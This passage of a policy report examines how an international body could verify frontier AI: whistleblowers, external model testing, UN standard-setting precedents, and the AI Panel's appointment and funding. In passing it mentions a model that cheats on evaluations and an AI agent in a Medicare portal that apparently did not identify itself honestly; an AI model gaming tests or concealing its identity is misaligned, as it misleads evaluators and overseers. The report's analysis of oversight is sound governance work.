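A verification body could interview many people at frontier developers. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers about well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A developer would struggle to keep so many people quiet about a practice they could all see was a sham. Payments can also encourage staff to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the American financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties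 that result from their information.

These methods are ready to use and have long precedents, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. A state could restrict the secret part of a project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. The number of potential witnesses may also fall as AI systems take over more of the research.

### Who can test frontier models today

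Outsiders already test some frontier models before release, mostly because developers let them. Britain's AI Security Institute does so by agreement with the companies and has no legal right to demand a model, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos for safety testing, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, from tomsmilton's personal newsletter. If so, almost every other government had to rely on findings from those two countries and the company itself.

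The institute has also piloted confidential computing with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The aim was to run safety tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Baker and colleagues consider the approach promising but expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

Private evaluators can get fairly deep access to AI models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risks. METR worked remotely, so it could query the model but not inspect the weights or the computers.

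An embedded evaluator would go further by working inside the company, as METR and Redwood Research did briefly at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. Over several months, an evaluator could see models that the company uses only internally, follow an alert from the first message to the final decision, and compare test results with everyday behaviour, which would address several of the weaknesses in model testing. But evaluators who work alongside a team for a year may come to share its assumptions, and they would depend on the company's goodwill, as METR does.

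The terms on which an evaluator can publish matter as much as its access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information. If a UN office accepted the same condition, governments could reasonably ask what the company had removed.

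## How recommendations become working standards

METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differed because testers have no agreed rule for scoring a model that cheats. A UN body could write such a rule, but the General Assembly could not impose it on a company or a laboratory. Other UN bodies that were equally unable to impose rules have written ones that airlines, hospitals and satellite operators must now follow, because organisations with legal authority adopted them.

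### Dangerous goods

A drum of acid may travel by lorry, ship and aircraft within a week, and everyone who handles it needs to recognise the danger. In April 1953 the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), whose members the Assembly elects, asked the Secretary-General to appoint up to nine experts to work on the problem. According to UNECE's *Information on the United Nations Economic and Social Council’s Committee of Experts* (1997), they had to group dangerous goods by type of risk, list the main ones, design labels people could understand without reading text, and recommend the simplest possible shipping papers.

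The committee's text, the United Nations' *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods*, is in its 24th revised edition. It gives petrol the number 1203 and a label with a flame, which firefighters in Brazil and Poland can recognise without knowing each other's language.

Governments nominate the experts and pay for them. A subcommittee meets three times over two years to work through proposals, and the full committee then adopts amendments, by majority vote if necessary. Non-governmental organisations may also submit proposals, which go to a vote if one member supports them. ECOSOC then recommends the new edition to governments and international organisations.

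The UN recommendations do not themselves bind shippers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) turns them into Technical Instructions for air cargo, and an annex to the main aviation treaty requires states to apply these instructions or notify ICAO of any differences. The International Maritime Organization keeps its code for ships closely in line with the UN text. A European treaty also follows the text closely for lorries that cross borders, and EU law extended the treaty's requirements to domestic journeys in 1997.

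The rules for lithium batteries are a useful precedent for AI because they include a test protocol. The committee's manual describes eight tests. The first simulates the low air pressure during a flight. A laboratory keeps the battery at about a ninth of normal pressure for at least six hours, and the battery must not leak or catch fire. Airlines can refuse batteries that have not passed, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to run the tests.

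National authorities punish violations. In 2016 the US aviation regulator proposed fining Amazon $350,000 for allegedly sending a gallon of corrosive drain cleaner by air without the right packaging or papers. The container leaked, and nine UPS workers needed treatment.

ECOSOC asked the committee in 1975 and again in 1977 to study whether a treaty should cover all forms of transport. The committee preferred to keep making recommendations, which it later rewrote as model regulations. According to an ECOSOC resolution in United Nations (1995), lawmakers could integrate these directly into national and international rules. Avoiding a treaty was probably a good decision, since every change to one might have needed a new round of ratifications. The drawback was uneven coverage. In 1997, UNECE could find no equivalent of Europe's road and rail agreements anywhere else, although most countries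 had based their domestic rules on the UN text.

### Radiation limits

Radiation protection needs an extra step, because UNSCEAR estimates how much harm radiation does but does not recommend limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body that a congress of radiologists founded in 1928, uses UNSCEAR's estimates and other research to recommend exposure limits. The IAEA, together with the World Health Organization and other agencies, then writes these limits into its safety standards. The standards bind the IAEA's own work and the projects it assists, but they apply to other activities only if national law adopts them.

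In the 1980s, new research on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki suggested that radiation caused more cancer than scientists had thought, and UNSCEAR reported higher risk estimates in 1988. Two years later the ICRP cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year to an average of 20 a year over five years. The IAEA published standards with the new limit in 1996. The EU required its members to put the limit into national law by May 2000, but the United States kept its limit of 50 a year.

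The law came twelve years after the finding, which is slow even for radiation protection, and the workers who received the higher doses in the meantime bore the risk.

The division of labour is still worth copying. UNSCEAR could remain a scientific body because the ICRP recommended the limits. The AI Panel does not recommend limits either, but AI has no equivalent of the ICRP to turn the Panel's assessment into recommended limits, or of the IAEA to turn those recommendations into an international standard. The ICRP also shows that the body recommending limits need not consist of governments, though critics have long complained that its leading members choose their own successors.

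### Space debris

The UN's guidelines on space debris began as a set that space agencies, including those of the United States, Russia and China, published in 2002. The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space adapted that set, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in resolution 62/217 on 22 December 2007, according to UNOOSA's *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines*. The seven guidelines include recommendations that satellite operators prevent explosions in orbit, avoid deliberate destruction and remove old satellites from crowded orbits.

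The agencies had suggested that a satellite in low orbit should come down within 25 years of the end of its mission, but the UN version contains only general guidance that operators should avoid a "long-term presence" there. Leaving out the number may have made agreement easier, but it left others to decide how long a satellite could stay.

Regulators and engineers filled the gap. Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation* describes how national regulators increasingly refer to standard 24113 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and how national licences make debris rules binding on operators. In 2023, the US communications regulator fined the television company Dish $150,000 under such a licence. Dish had promised to move an old satellite 300 km above its working orbit, but the satellite ran short of fuel and Dish left it only about 122 km above.

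Compliance has been uneven, according to the European Space Agency's yearly counts. In recent years, operators have cleared most retiring satellites from geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above one point on the equator. In lower orbits, for most of the 2010s, operators succeeded with fewer than half of the satellites that needed a manoeuvre to come down in time, though the record has since improved.

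The difference is partly commercial. Clearing a geostationary position uses about three months' worth of fuel, but the operator often wants the position for its next satellite. An operator in low orbit gains much less from using its last fuel on disposal, because most of the benefit goes to others.

Governments have also ignored the guidelines when military aims were at stake. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites in a weapons test, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The test did not breach any obligation under the guidelines because they are voluntary.

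### Why some texts worked better than others

Experts drafted all three texts, so the differences in compliance have more to do with legal adoption and commercial interest. A battery maker that skips the UN tests may lose access to air freight within days, while a satellite operator in the 2010s could often leave a dead satellite in low orbit without losing anything.

Regular revision matters too. The dangerous goods committee issues amendments every two years, and ECOSOC (2025) reports that the latest set was for worldwide use from 2025. The outer space committee had still not revised its 2007 text in 2022, when the American regulator cut the time new satellites may stay in low orbit after their missions end from 25 years to five. Companies will look elsewhere for the rule that applies to them when a standard falls behind, although the outdated standard does not necessarily do harm.

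### Who writes AI standards now

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, have a joint committee on AI that includes American and Chinese experts. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting mistakes. Auditors can certify companies against it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. But the standard does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous to release, so a certificate is evidence about a company's procedures, not its models.

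The ITU has published or is preparing more than 470 AI standards and related documents, according to its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026). Most concern subjects such as telephone networks, video and smart cities. The ITU's most relevant work for frontier AI covers security threats from AI agents and ways for agents to identify themselves. An identification standard might have helped Australian officials trace the agent in the Medicare portal, if the agent had identified itself honestly.

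The ITU also runs a database of over 800 AI standards and publications with ISO, the IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. The database covers part of what the UN's advisory body wanted from a Standards Exchange, but listing standards together does not make them compatible. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) reported that 179 ITU member states agreed in November 2026 to support the development of international AI standards, but the listed priorities did not add any test for frontier models.

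In Europe, standards can have much greater legal effect. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has approved and cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its product meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* names ten areas in which it asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It also explains that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

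The European bodies were under such pressure that in October 2025 they decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says the bodies will deal with the remaining comments in the next version. The first of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

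However, these European standards cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, not frontier models as such. For frontier models, the EU has the voluntary code of practice, which requires a developer's tests to be valid and reproducible but lets the developer define much of what counts as an acceptable risk. Following the code does not give a developer the presumption of compliance that following an approved standard does. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025.

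### The network of government institutes

Government bodies that test AI models founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sign of evolving priorities. The American member, which evaluates frontier models for the US government, had already dropped "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) notes.

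UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out several principles the members had agreed on by February 2026. Testers should state their purpose in advance, publish enough for others to repeat the work, report the uncertainty of their results and consider different languages. The members had not settled which tests to do first, what information to withhold, or how to test a whole AI system rather than a model.

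In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers. Under the guidance, testers who compare models should always use the same scoring rules, but they may adapt the questions' wording to each model if they want to learn the most it can do. They should also check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement.

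The guidance leaves out the tests that matter most for frontier risks: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, measures of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It refers readers elsewhere for some of these. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so a tester could follow every step and still not know whether the score is alarming. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

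### The missing thresholds and protocols

| What a frontier standard needs | Closest existing text | What states have not agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold for closer scrutiny | 10^25 FLOP in the EU, 10^26 in California | One figure, or one way of counting towards it |
| A level of dangerous capability | Developers' own policies, which the EU code requires | Which result should delay a release |
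| A test protocol for agents | Guidance from institutes and private evaluators | Tools, time limits and how to mark cheating |
| Recognition of results | None for frontier models | Whose tests other governments accept |

A protocol must even fix the number of attempts. Suppose a law demands extra safeguards for any model that completes a certain hacking task more than half of the time, and a model's true success rate is exactly 50 percent. For n attempts, the standard error of the measured rate is

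√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n).

With 20 attempts, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. If two honest laboratories each made 20 attempts, their results would differ by at least 20 points about a quarter of the time, so one might report 40 percent and the other 60. With 400 attempts each, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points and such a gap would almost never occur. The laboratories could still disagree about a model so close to the limit, and the standard would need a rule for such cases.

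### What a UN text could add

A UN-created body could bring in states that the network leaves out, including China, India and all of Latin America. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that participants at the first Global Dialogue heard that developing countries need help with evaluations and incident reporting. A government with no testing institute gains little from a guide to running one, but it could use a short international text on what to ask a developer for.

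That text could resemble the dangerous goods recommendations. It would define training compute, sort incidents by severity, list what every test report must contain and describe a few protocols in enough detail for different laboratories to repeat them. National laws could then refer to it. California already requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety policies, so a UN text could influence companies there without a change in the law.

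If governments recognized the same test results, developers would have a commercial reason to comply, which they now mostly lack. OECD members have had such an arrangement for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical using the agreed methods and quality controls, the other members have to accept the data and cannot demand the same test again. A UN body could keep a list of AI testing laboratories that meet its standard, and a developer could then show one set of results to dozens of governments.

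But developers would look for the most lenient laboratory on the list. The UN body could discourage this by regularly sending every laboratory the same model to test and removing those whose results were consistently wrong. The institutes' network has some experience with joint testing. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise in which members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. For tests on biological weapons, the United States and China would probably insist on using their own laboratories, regardless of which ones were listed.

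A UN body could keep its definitions stable for two years at a time and let an expert committee change test tasks and thresholds within weeks. Test tasks and thresholds need the faster process because UN agreement can be slow. The outer space committee's later guidelines on sustainability took nine years, from the start of the working group in 2010 to approval in 2019, as SpaceNews reported. A list of test questions that took that long to agree would be worthless. ICAO has shown that a slow system can also act quickly. On 22 February 2016 its governing council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the ban took effect on 1 April, long before the next regular edition of the Technical Instructions.

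The other objection is duplication. The ITU's database already has more than 800 entries, so a new committee that wrote its own tests from scratch would waste scarce experts' time and might contradict the institutes. It would do better to adopt existing protocols, as the outer space committee did with the agencies' debris guidelines. But the Chinese space agency belonged to the group that wrote those guidelines, whereas China has had no part in the network's guidance. Beijing may be reluctant to endorse a text written by ten governments when it was not among them, so the UN body would first need to let Chinese laboratories try the protocols and propose changes. This would duplicate some work, but it seems worthwhile for a test that both countries with most of the world's computing power might use.

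## Who appoints, pays and staffs the body

A UN list of approved AI testing laboratories, or a UN finding about a company's training run, would carry little weight if governments suspected that one country had picked the people who produced it. The body's credibility therefore depends largely on the clauses about nominations, salaries and budgets. Diplomats argued over such clauses for six months in 2025 while designing the AI Panel.

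### The drafts of resolution 79/325

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which started from the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The paper proposed open nominations under a selection committee. It also proposed that the panel give early warnings and "initiate targeted research" on gaps in countries' abilities.

The first full draft divided the panel into 20 experts and 40 advisers, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Secretary-General would appoint the experts, who would choose the research topics and oversee everything the panel published. The General Assembly would elect the advisers to help them, so governments would choose most of the members but not those who oversaw the panel's publications.

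The next version gave the choice to a separate 20-member committee. States would have elected half the committee through a new "Plenary on AI", an Assembly body meeting twice a year, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Within three weeks, the text no longer included either body.

| Draft (2025) | Size | Who chooses the members | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
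| 28 February | Open | A selection committee oversees nominations | The panel may initiate some research |
| 19 March | 20 experts and 40 advisers | The Secretary-General appoints the experts, and the Assembly elects the advisers | Candidates must disclose their interests |
| 15 May | 40 | A committee of 20, half from states and half from the Secretary-General | The panel works from existing research |
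| 4 June | 40 | The Secretary-General recommends a "closed list", and the Assembly appoints | Disclosure becomes optional |
| 24 June | 40 | As on 4 June, without the word "closed" | Disclosure is compulsory again; at most two members per nationality; no UN employees |
| 17 July | 40 | As on 24 June | At most two members per affiliation, with no limit on nationality; no mention of states' nominations |
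| 26 August (adopted) | 40 | As on 24 June | At most two members per nationality or affiliation; states' nominations return |

The adopted text allows no more than two panel members of the same nationality and no more than two with the same affiliation. Without the affiliation limit, a company with offices in five countries could have placed ten employees on the panel. Ten American universities could have supplied 20 Americans if the text had limited only affiliation.

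The May draft also narrowed the panel's mandate, limiting it to existing research. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation, had asked for a clear statement that the panel would not conduct new research. Other participants may have wanted the same change, so the timing does not prove that business lobbying caused it. The ICC also wanted company scientists among the members, because much AI expertise is in the private sector (ICC 2025).

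In July the two lead ambassadors tried to close the negotiations with a "silence procedure", under which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. They set the deadline for 1 p.m. on 18 July, the day after the draft came out (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025). A government presumably objected, because the Assembly adopted a different text more than a month later. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the most significant late change was the removal of a planned declaration on AI governance, which governments would have negotiated before the 2027 review. The Assembly agreed to consultations instead.

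### From 2,600 candidates to 40

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 was appointed. Members are unpaid. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill heads, had reviewed the candidates independently. He announced his list on 4 February 2026 (IISD, 2026), and the Assembly voted on it on 12 February.

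The list includes 19 women and 21 men. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Members do not always work in the country they are listed for. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* show that those listed for Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach at American universities. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, which is the limit.

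Four members work for large American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The resolution requires members to disclose such interests when they apply and throughout their terms. But it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule on when a member should stay out of a discussion. Such a rule would have helped with the AI Panel's September brief on the Hugging Face attack, because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with it. These ties are not evidence that any of these members slanted the text, but a published rule would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

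### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote, but it demanded a vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

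AP reported that Lauren Lovelace of the US mission complained about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. She mainly objected to the UN governing AI at all, and no selection procedure could have resolved that. Her complaint about transparency is partly justified. The UN published its criteria, the number of applicants and the reviewers' institutions, but it does not explain in its FAQ how the reviewers weighed expertise against geography or how much a government's nomination helped. The review was also less independent than Guterres suggested, because Gill's office coordinates the panel's secretariat, and the ITU and UNESCO supply some of the secretariat's staff.

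The replies largely avoided the question. Uruguay regretted the vote on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. Its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) credited Guterres with trying to represent many regions. Mexico praised the "reflection and diligence" behind the selection. Britain made the most useful suggestion, asking the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

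Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine's delegate said that Russia had nominated him, and that his work managing a leading state-owned bank could create a conflict of interest. Neznamov is managing director for "human-centric AI" at the bank, Sberbank, though he does not run it, and he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The concern is reasonable, but other members also have government links. Japan's member, for example, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Cabinet Office.

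Ukraine abstained on all 40 names because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Separate votes would have let Ukraine oppose only Neznamov, but they would also have let other governments try to block the Israeli, Iranian, American or Chinese candidates. The panel might then have lost the people whose presence makes its reports acceptable in those countries.

### Delegates, rosters and staff inspectors

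Governments appoint their own delegates to UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, so the Secretary-General doesn't have to defend a list of appointees. The states get expertise they trust, and they can replace a delegate they are unhappy with. This has worked tolerably well for radiation, where outsiders can repeat the measurements. It would work badly for a body that had to decide whether an American company's declaration was false, because the American delegate would be answerable to the American government.

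A roster of experts, like the one used by the Secretary-General's Mechanism, suits rare investigations. But an AI verification office would have regular work, and experts who did that work for two weeks a year would struggle to keep up with the technology.

Many of the experts at UNSCOM, the UN's weapons inspection body in Iraq, were on loan from governments, which often went on paying their salaries. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections as cover for its own spying, including eavesdropping on Iraqi security communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of espionage, and the reports made its accusation far more credible. When the Security Council created UNMOVIC to replace UNSCOM later that year, it made the staff UN employees under Article 100 of the Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government. It also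 paid for the inspections out of Iraq's oil revenue, so they did not depend on American or British donations.

The IAEA, too, hires its inspectors as its own staff, and its Statute forbids them to take outside instructions. They can build up years of experience, though the agency's professional staff normally leave after about seven years. An AI inspector on the same terms might spend the last of those years hoping for a job at a company under inspection. The office would therefore need to make former inspectors wait, perhaps two years, before joining a developer they had examined, and compensate them for the wait.

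### Assessed and voluntary money

Member states fund the UN's regular budget through assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares set by the General Assembly. The United States owes 22 percent and China about 20 percent. Governments, foundations and companies can also make voluntary contributions, but they may attach conditions and can stop giving at any time.

The hypothetical resolution founded an AI Verification Office with 60 staff and $20 million for its first year. Under the Assembly's rules, states could not vote on it until the Secretariat had estimated the cost, including the number and grade of posts, travel and equipment. A small advisory committee would examine the estimate and might recommend less, as it often does. The Assembly's budget committee, in which every state has a seat, would then settle the figure. Since 1986 that committee has tried to decide by consensus,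 which gives the largest contributors more influence than their single votes would.

The United States would owe only $4.4 million of the $20 million, but it objects to small sums too. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation warned that a new UN mechanism on cybersecurity "must not add any new exorbitant costs to the UN budget".

The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the AI Panel "within existing resources and mandates", so its resolution created no new posts. The Assembly also encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate, provided that the contributions are made public.

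The preliminary report lists 21 people in the secretariat. Nine come from Gill's office, including two who handle fundraising and logistics. Another nine are rapporteurs on loan from elsewhere in the UN system, such as the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. The remaining three, from the United Nations University, help with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel's members rather than to UN managers on the report's content, which is a sensible way to protect the text.

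The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation that eBay's founder set up. The secretariat acknowledges that without them the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI). So the existing resources were not enough even for 40 unpaid experts who held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The list of donors does not give the size of any contribution, so readers can't tell whether the panel could continue if it lost one donor.

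The UN also had few staff to spare in 2026, and an agency that is laying off its own specialists has good reason to recall those it has lent. Guterres warned in January of "imminent financial collapse", after states had ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget, most of it owed by the United States. The Assembly had just approved a smaller budget for 2026 that cut more than 2,500 posts. UN rules at the time also required the organisation to credit members for unspent money, which was often unspent because members had not paid it.

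The IAEA gives a better idea of what inspection costs. In the early 2020s it spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards and had about 280 inspectors, or a little over €500,000 per inspector. Most of that goes to the laboratories, cameras, data analysts and travel that inspectors depend on, rather than to their pay. At the same rate, the 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate for checking AI chips would cost about €125 million a year. Doubling their number to match today's larger stock of chips would raise the cost to €250 million, somewhat less than a tenth of the UN's regular budget. A voluntary office with a few willing host countries could begin with far less, but $20 million would not fund a body comparable to the IAEA.

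Assessed contributions usually give better protection to a body that publishes unwelcome findings, because a state that dislikes a finding still owes its share. But the two largest contributors, the United States and China, are also home to nearly all the AI companies that inspectors would examine, and the United States has withheld money before. The UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Syria began in 2017 on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, and moved to the regular budget in 2020 over Russian opposition. An AI office could start the same way, with friendly governments paying for three years in advance. It should refuse money from AI developers, even if the donations are disclosed.

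### What inspectors need and panel members do not

An inspectorate would need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than a panel that reviews published research. The panel can accept a member who works for Meta, but an inspectorate could hardly send that person to examine Google's training logs. It would need to bar its staff from holding shares in AI companies, chip makers and large cloud providers, and to decide in advance which staff must recuse themselves from which cases.

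**Security clearance** is harder, because governments grant clearances mainly to their own citizens and the UN has no equivalent that they all accept. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. The United States would surely reject Chinese inspectors at a frontier developer, and China would do the same to Americans. Using teams from third countries could reduce the problem, but each host would still want to vet them. A host that could reject any number of inspectors would in effect choose its own. An agreement with the host could allow a fixed number of objections and send further ones to the office's director, who could publish them.

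Companies would worry more about their trade secrets. An inspector who learns how a developer halved its training costs could leave with the idea without taking any documents. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW's head to discipline staff who leak confidential information, and allows him to lift their immunity in serious cases, but it exempts the OPCW itself from liability for such leaks. Chemical companies have to accept this because their governments have ratified the treaty, but an AI company dealing with a voluntary office can refuse, so the office would probably have to offer some form of insurance as well as arbitration. Inspectors would also have less to leak if they read sensitive material on the company's premises, as IAEA inspectors do.

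Pay would be a constant difficulty. The UN bases professional salaries on those of the US federal civil service. A mid-level specialist in New York takes home about $150,000 a year, while a senior researcher at a leading AI company may earn several times as much, largely in shares. Paying 20 of the office's 60 staff $600,000 each to compete would take $12 million of its $20 million budget. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited people from leading developers for less than they could earn in industry, partly because it offers early access to models and many researchers consider its work important. A UN office without such access would have less to offer. It could hire a small permanent staff and buy testing from outside laboratories.

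The UN already has a workable form of **immunity** for experts. The AI Panel's members are "experts on mission", a status under a 1946 convention that protects them from arrest while on duty and from lawsuits over what they say or write in their work. The United States and China are both parties to the convention. The protection was tested in the 1990s, when companies in Malaysia sued a UN expert on judicial independence, Param Cumaraswamy, over remarks in a magazine interview. They and other plaintiffs claimed about $112 million in damages. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised, by 14 votes to 1, that he was immune under the convention.

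An inspector who reports that a company misstated its training compute may well face a similar lawsuit, since the finding could cut the company's value by billions. Immunity would protect the inspector but leave the company unable to go to court if the finding was careless or malicious. The 1946 convention lets the Secretary-General waive immunity when it would impede justice, but only he can make that decision. The office would do better to let companies respond to a draft finding before publication, and to assign any complaint to a reviewer who took no part in the inspection.

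## Institutional designs proposed for frontier AI

Researchers, former diplomats and campaigners have proposed many international institutions for AI. *International AI Institutions* (2023), a survey of earlier proposals by Maas and Villalobos, identifies seven models. An institution could build scientific consensus, build political consensus and set norms, coordinate national policies, enforce standards or restrictions, respond to emergencies, carry out joint research, or distribute the benefits of AI. Only enforcement clearly requires a right to enter data centres, so most of these models could begin without a treaty.

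### Separate bodies for separate jobs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched four bodies, each based on existing organisations. Three of the paper's 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, companies that such bodies would oversee.

Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to agree on the technology's opportunities and risks. The General Assembly created a very similar body, the AI Panel, two years later. Ho and colleagues warned that the experts might not easily reach consensus because there was too little research on frontier risks, and that governments might push the experts towards their own interests. They thought a less official panel might react faster.

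The proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. In the least intrusive form of monitoring, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation could also check whether each state has adopted good regulations and enforces them, as ICAO does for aviation. The most intrusive option would be to search for large data centres and send inspectors into them, which states would find much harder to accept. To attract members, the organisation could offer access to AI technology or computing power, and its members could refuse AI imports from countries without its certificate.

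A Frontier AI Collaborative would obtain advanced AI for countries that cannot afford to develop it, as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies. Access could also reward countries that accept safety rules. But the most useful general-purpose systems are dual-use, so the Collaborative might have to exclude states that it suspects of hostile plans. Finally, an AI Safety Project would gather researchers in one large laboratory, like the particle physics centre CERN. They would need access to companies' models, which companies might refuse for fear of theft. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the developers that most need them.

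Ho and colleagues do not claim that their grouping of the functions is the best one. They also leave open how members would vote and whether existing organisations could do the work.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) proposed a more modest design. It made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the work. The dialogue would have met twice a year, and states could have voluntarily shared information there about AI incidents that overwhelmed their agencies. The General Assembly reduced the dialogue to one meeting a year and left out incident-sharing.

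Guterres had suggested an agency like the IAEA, but the advisory body did not recommend one. It reasoned that nuclear technology depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, whereas AI covers a vast range of software in public and private hands. Gill, a member of the body, said at the launch that no agency was needed for now but that the body wanted the possibility studied, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. The advisory body expected that states might need an institution with the power to verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It also conceded that a response could come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge. After the Hugging Face attack, the body's condition for such an institution looks much closer to being met than it did in 2024.

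### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for how states oversee civilian AI. A state would pass the necessary laws and give a regulator the power to license developers and hold them liable. The organisation would then examine the state's system and certify the jurisdiction. It would not inspect developers or certify individual companies or models.

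Certified states would enforce the scheme through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could depend on adopting these measures. A state that didn't restrict trade with uncertified jurisdictions would then risk losing its own certificate, so each new member would increase the pressure on the countries still outside.

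If a carmaker in a certified country bought a coding model from a developer in an uncertified one and used it to write braking software, every other certified state could refuse the cars at its border. The carmaker would then either change supplier or press the developer's government to seek certification. But customs officers cannot tell which model wrote a line of code, so they would have to rely on suppliers' declarations, and a car may contain software from dozens of firms.

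One precedent for the scheme is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 without a treaty. It assesses how well countries prevent money laundering. Banks refuse customers from countries on its blacklist or treat them with suspicion, and many governments outside the task force follow its standards because, as Ho and colleagues note, they believe it is in their own interest.

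Trade pressure works best on countries that need foreign markets more than those markets need them. If a small country earns $10 billion a year from AI-based exports and certified states buy 60 percent of them, refusing certification could cost it up to $6 billion a year. But if the United States refused, companies in the certified states would have to give up American models, and their governments might well abandon the ban before Washington passed a law. Chip exports offer better leverage because a few producers outside the United States and China control essential steps in chipmaking. But Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced processors, is not a UN member. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, so a body that certifies "jurisdictions" could include it more easily if the body were outside the UN.

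### A convention first, an agency later

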